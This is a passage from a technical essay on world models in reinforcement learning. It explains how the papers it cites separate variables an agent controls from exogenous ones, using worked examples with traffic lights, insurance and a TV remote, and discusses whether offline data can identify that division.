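The planner from Luo and colleagues averages over the futures that can follow a code, but this doesn't solve the problem either. If the code already specifies that the pedestrian steps aside, the pedestrian will do so in every sampled future.

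### Dividing the state

When the data include the agent's actions, a model can instead learn which parts of the state respond to them. A variable x is exogenous if

P(x′ | x, a) = P(x′ | x)

for every action a. In words, once the current value of x is known, the action doesn't help predict the next one. The weather is exogenous for a taxi driver, while the taxi's position is endogenous, meaning that the driver's actions affect it.

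Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use this division to simplify the learning problem. Let e be the endogenous part of the state, and suppose the reward is a sum r_x(x) + r_e(e, x, a). The value of a policy π is then also a sum:

V^π(e, x) = V_x(x) + V_e^π(e, x)

The first term is the same for every policy because the agent can't influence x or the reward that depends on x alone. The agent can therefore ignore that reward and maximise only the second term.

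Doing so can save a lot of data. Suppose the weather makes a driver's daily income vary with a standard deviation of 10, and everything else adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is 101 with the weather's contribution and 1 without it, so estimating a policy's value to the same accuracy takes about 100 times fewer days once that contribution is gone. In general, if G_x and G_e are the two parts of the return,

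Var(G_x + G_e) = Var(G_x) + Var(G_e) + 2 Cov(G_x, G_e)

Removing G_x therefore reduces the variance only if Var(G_x) + 2 Cov(G_x, G_e) is positive. Dietterich and colleagues derive a condition of this kind and present two algorithms for finding the exogenous variables. In their tests on several decision problems, the algorithms significantly sped up learning.

The condition fails for insurance. In the earlier example, an accident costs 50 with probability 0.1, and a premium of 1 covers it. The accident's cost is an exogenous reward, and the payout is an endogenous one because it depends on buying the policy. An insured agent's total return is always −1, so it has no variance. If the accident's cost is removed from the reward, the insured agent's return is 49 after an accident and −1 otherwise, which has a variance of 225. The agent still makes the right decision, since buying insurance now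 returns 4 on average and not buying it returns 0. But this works only if the accident itself, an exogenous variable, stays in the model.

### Four kinds of information

*Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) also considers whether a variable matters for the reward. In its example, a person opens a curtain to let in sunlight and startles a bird, while a plane crosses the sky. The table shows this alongside a driving example from *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

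| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls it | Curtain; the car's speed and position | Bird; music in the car |
| Agent doesn't control it | Weather; surrounding vehicles | Plane; distant scenery |

A Denoised MDP divides its latent state into x, y and z. The actions influence x, y evolves on its own, and z may depend on everything but affects neither the reward nor the other two parts. The reward is the sum of a term that depends on x and a term that depends on y. The agent plans with x alone. Many divisions fit the same data, including one that puts everything into x, so training penalizes information in x more heavily than information in y or z. This tends to keep information out of x when y or z can hold it.

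Wang and colleagues report that this improved control when distractions were added to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, and RoboDesk, a robotic manipulation task. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which presents a competing method, describes the performance of Wang and colleagues' method under distraction as moderate and more variable.

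The curtain example is slightly misleading. Opening the curtain is the best action in any weather, but it brings in more light on a sunny day, so the curtain and the weather don't affect the light in the room separately. If an open curtain also let heat escape, the person would have to look at the weather before deciding.

### A traffic light the agent can't change

A traffic light on a fixed timer changes regardless of what a car does. An agent driving on another road can ignore the light's colour. It could also ignore the colour if a green light only added a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the car did. At the junction, however, the best action depends on the colour.

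Suppose crossing on green is worth 1, crossing on red is worth −10, and turning back is worth 0. The light is green half the time, and the driver sees it before deciding. The driver crosses on green and turns back on red, so going to the junction is worth ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5.

In a model that discards the light, crossing is worth ½ · 1 − ½ · 10 = −4.5 and turning back is worth 0, so the junction is worth 0. In a model that lets the planner choose the light's colour, the junction is worth 1. A planner using the first model wrongly avoids the junction when a side road is worth 0.3, and a planner using the second wrongly goes to the junction when the side road is worth 0.7.

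An agent that discards the light chooses its action as if it were averaging over the colours, even though it will know the colour by then. A correct planner averages earlier, when it decides whether to go to the junction, and lets the later action depend on the colour. An agent may still need to predict, watch and react to a variable it can't influence.

Wang and colleagues mention traffic lights and the wind in sailing as uncontrollable things an agent shouldn't ignore. In their model, an uncontrollable variable can safely go into y only if its effect on the reward is purely additive. A perfectly fitted model would therefore keep the traffic light in x. But the penalty on information in x makes the model more likely to leave the light out if this makes its predictions only slightly worse.

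Liu and colleagues dispute the conclusion that an agent needs only controllable, reward-relevant information. Their model, IFactor, gives the policy everything that affects the reward, whether or not the agent controls it. The disagreement is partly about names, since x in a Denoised MDP may include the light. But the two models also differ in whether an action can directly change the prediction for the light, which matters for spurious controllability.

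### A branch without the action as input

*Iso-Dream* (2022) splits the world model into two branches, one for changes the agent can control and one for changes it can't. An inverse-dynamics objective during training encourages the controllable branch to contain what the actions affect. The agent estimates the value of a situation from the current controllable state and a forecast of the uncontrollable branch several steps ahead. This can help a self-driving car, for example, avoid a vehicle about to cross its path. The paper reports that the method clearly outperformed existing approaches in several visual control and prediction tasks.

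A model branch that doesn't receive the action as input can prevent one form of confounding. Suppose a model is trained on recordings of drivers who can see a countdown that the camera misses. The light is green and will turn red in half the cases, and the drivers brake whenever it is about to change. If the model uses the action to predict the light, it predicts that the light will always stay green when the car accelerates. The planner therefore accelerates and expects a reward of 1, although crossing without seeing the countdown yields −4.5 on average. If the branch predicts the light from the light alone, it predicts red half the time whatever the car does.

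This helps only if the light ends up in the right branch, and an inverse model may misplace it. If the next frame shows a red light, the driver probably braked, so the light helps the inverse model guess the action. The inverse model learns which changes accompany an action, including some that the action doesn't cause. The planner also needs to know what happens when a car crosses on red, and data from careful drivers has no examples of that.

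During training, the agent may use a forecast of the uncontrollable branch if the real agent could make the same forecast at that moment. But if training draws one random future for the traffic, shows it to the agent and then makes exactly that future occur, the agent chooses its actions knowing what will happen, as in hindsight optimisation.

### Whether data can reveal the division

Video of a television whose channel sometimes changes doesn't show whether the set is faulty or someone is using a remote control. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, uses this example to explain why video of a single person's behaviour generally can't separate actions from chance. Suppose the channel changes in 30 percent of the steps. The set may be changing by itself. The viewer may be pressing a button in 30 percent of the steps, and the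 button always works. Or the viewer may be pressing it in half the steps, and it works 60 percent of the time. A planner that wants to change the channel would estimate its chance of success as 30, 100 or 60 percent, depending on which explanation it had learned, and more video of the same behaviour wouldn't show which is right.

Comparing several viewers can help. If the channel changes 30 percent of the time for one viewer and 70 percent for another, and viewers affect the set only through their actions, then some action must make a difference. Schur proves that the actions and their effects can be recovered if the viewers are diverse enough, except for the actions' names, which a few labelled examples can supply. Among the explanations that fit the data, the method picks the one in which the actions' effects differ least. In this example, that explanation is that the channel changes 70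 percent of the time after a press and 30 percent without one.

With only two possible actions, Schur's diversity condition requires one viewer who always presses the button and another who never does. If both press it only some of the time, the method underestimates the button's effect, which is usually less dangerous for a planner than overestimating it. The method also assumes that viewers differ only in their actions. If the second viewer owns a less reliable television, that assumption is false, and the method would attribute the television's faults to the remote control.

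Other proofs avoid the problem by excluding chance. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, shows that a version of LAPO's objective recovers the true actions under certain conditions, including that the current frame and the action completely determine the next frame. Any difference between two possible next frames is then due to the action, so there are no chance events for the code to capture. Lachapelle also shows that recovery can fail if the recorded agent always takes the same action in the same situation, since the forward model can then ignore the code.

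Liu and colleagues do allow chance, and their method uses actions and rewards as well as images. They prove that a model can recover the four kinds of information as separate blocks, though not the individual variables within a block. This is enough for a policy, which only requires the right blocks as input. The proof assumes that the images and later returns together determine all the hidden variables, and that the relationship between them is sufficiently varied, which rules out purely linear relationships. It also assumes that every real influence appears in the data as a statistical dependence.

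Lee and colleagues assume in their analysis that the recorded agent's actions don't depend on exogenous variables once the endogenous state is known. This is reasonable if the disturbance is a flickering screen behind a robot, but it is false for any driver who stops at red lights, because the light is exogenous and affects what the driver does. The theory therefore doesn't cover the exogenous variables that matter most for decisions.

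### Partial, delayed and unrecorded influence

An agent can influence many things without fully controlling them. In the earlier driving example, signalling raises the chance that a neighbouring driver makes room from 20 to 70 percent. If half the recorded drivers signalled, a model that treats the neighbour as exogenous predicts room 45 percent of the time with or without a signal, so its planner assigns no benefit to signalling.

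The random number w from the first section gives a better division. The neighbour makes room when w is below 0.2, or below 0.7 after a signal. Only w is exogenous, since the neighbour's behaviour depends on both w and the signal, so the model should separate the agent's influence from chance within the neighbour's response instead of classing the whole neighbour as controllable or exogenous. IFactor partly allows this, because the agent's car can affect surrounding vehicles at the next step even though the action does not directly affect them. In a Denoised MDP, y evolves strictly on its own, so a vehicle that reacts to the agent belongs in x.

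A delay can hide an agent's influence. Suppose a pedestrian presses a button and the traffic light changes 30 steps later. If a lamp shows that someone has pressed the button, a model can learn that pressing turns on the lamp and that the lamp precedes the change. Without the lamp, a press makes no visible difference to the light one step later, so a single-step test classifies the light as exogenous. Comparing frames further apart can reveal the connection, but Nikulin and colleagues' inverse model compared frames at most ten steps apart, so it would still miss this one.

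If nobody in the recordings ever presses the button, even a model with a long memory can't learn what it does. The light is then exogenous with respect to every recorded action, but not with respect to pressing the button. A cautious planner won't press it, while one that relies on the network's prediction may overestimate its effect. The agent can learn the actual effect by pressing the button at times chosen independently of the traffic and comparing the results with what happens when it doesn't press.
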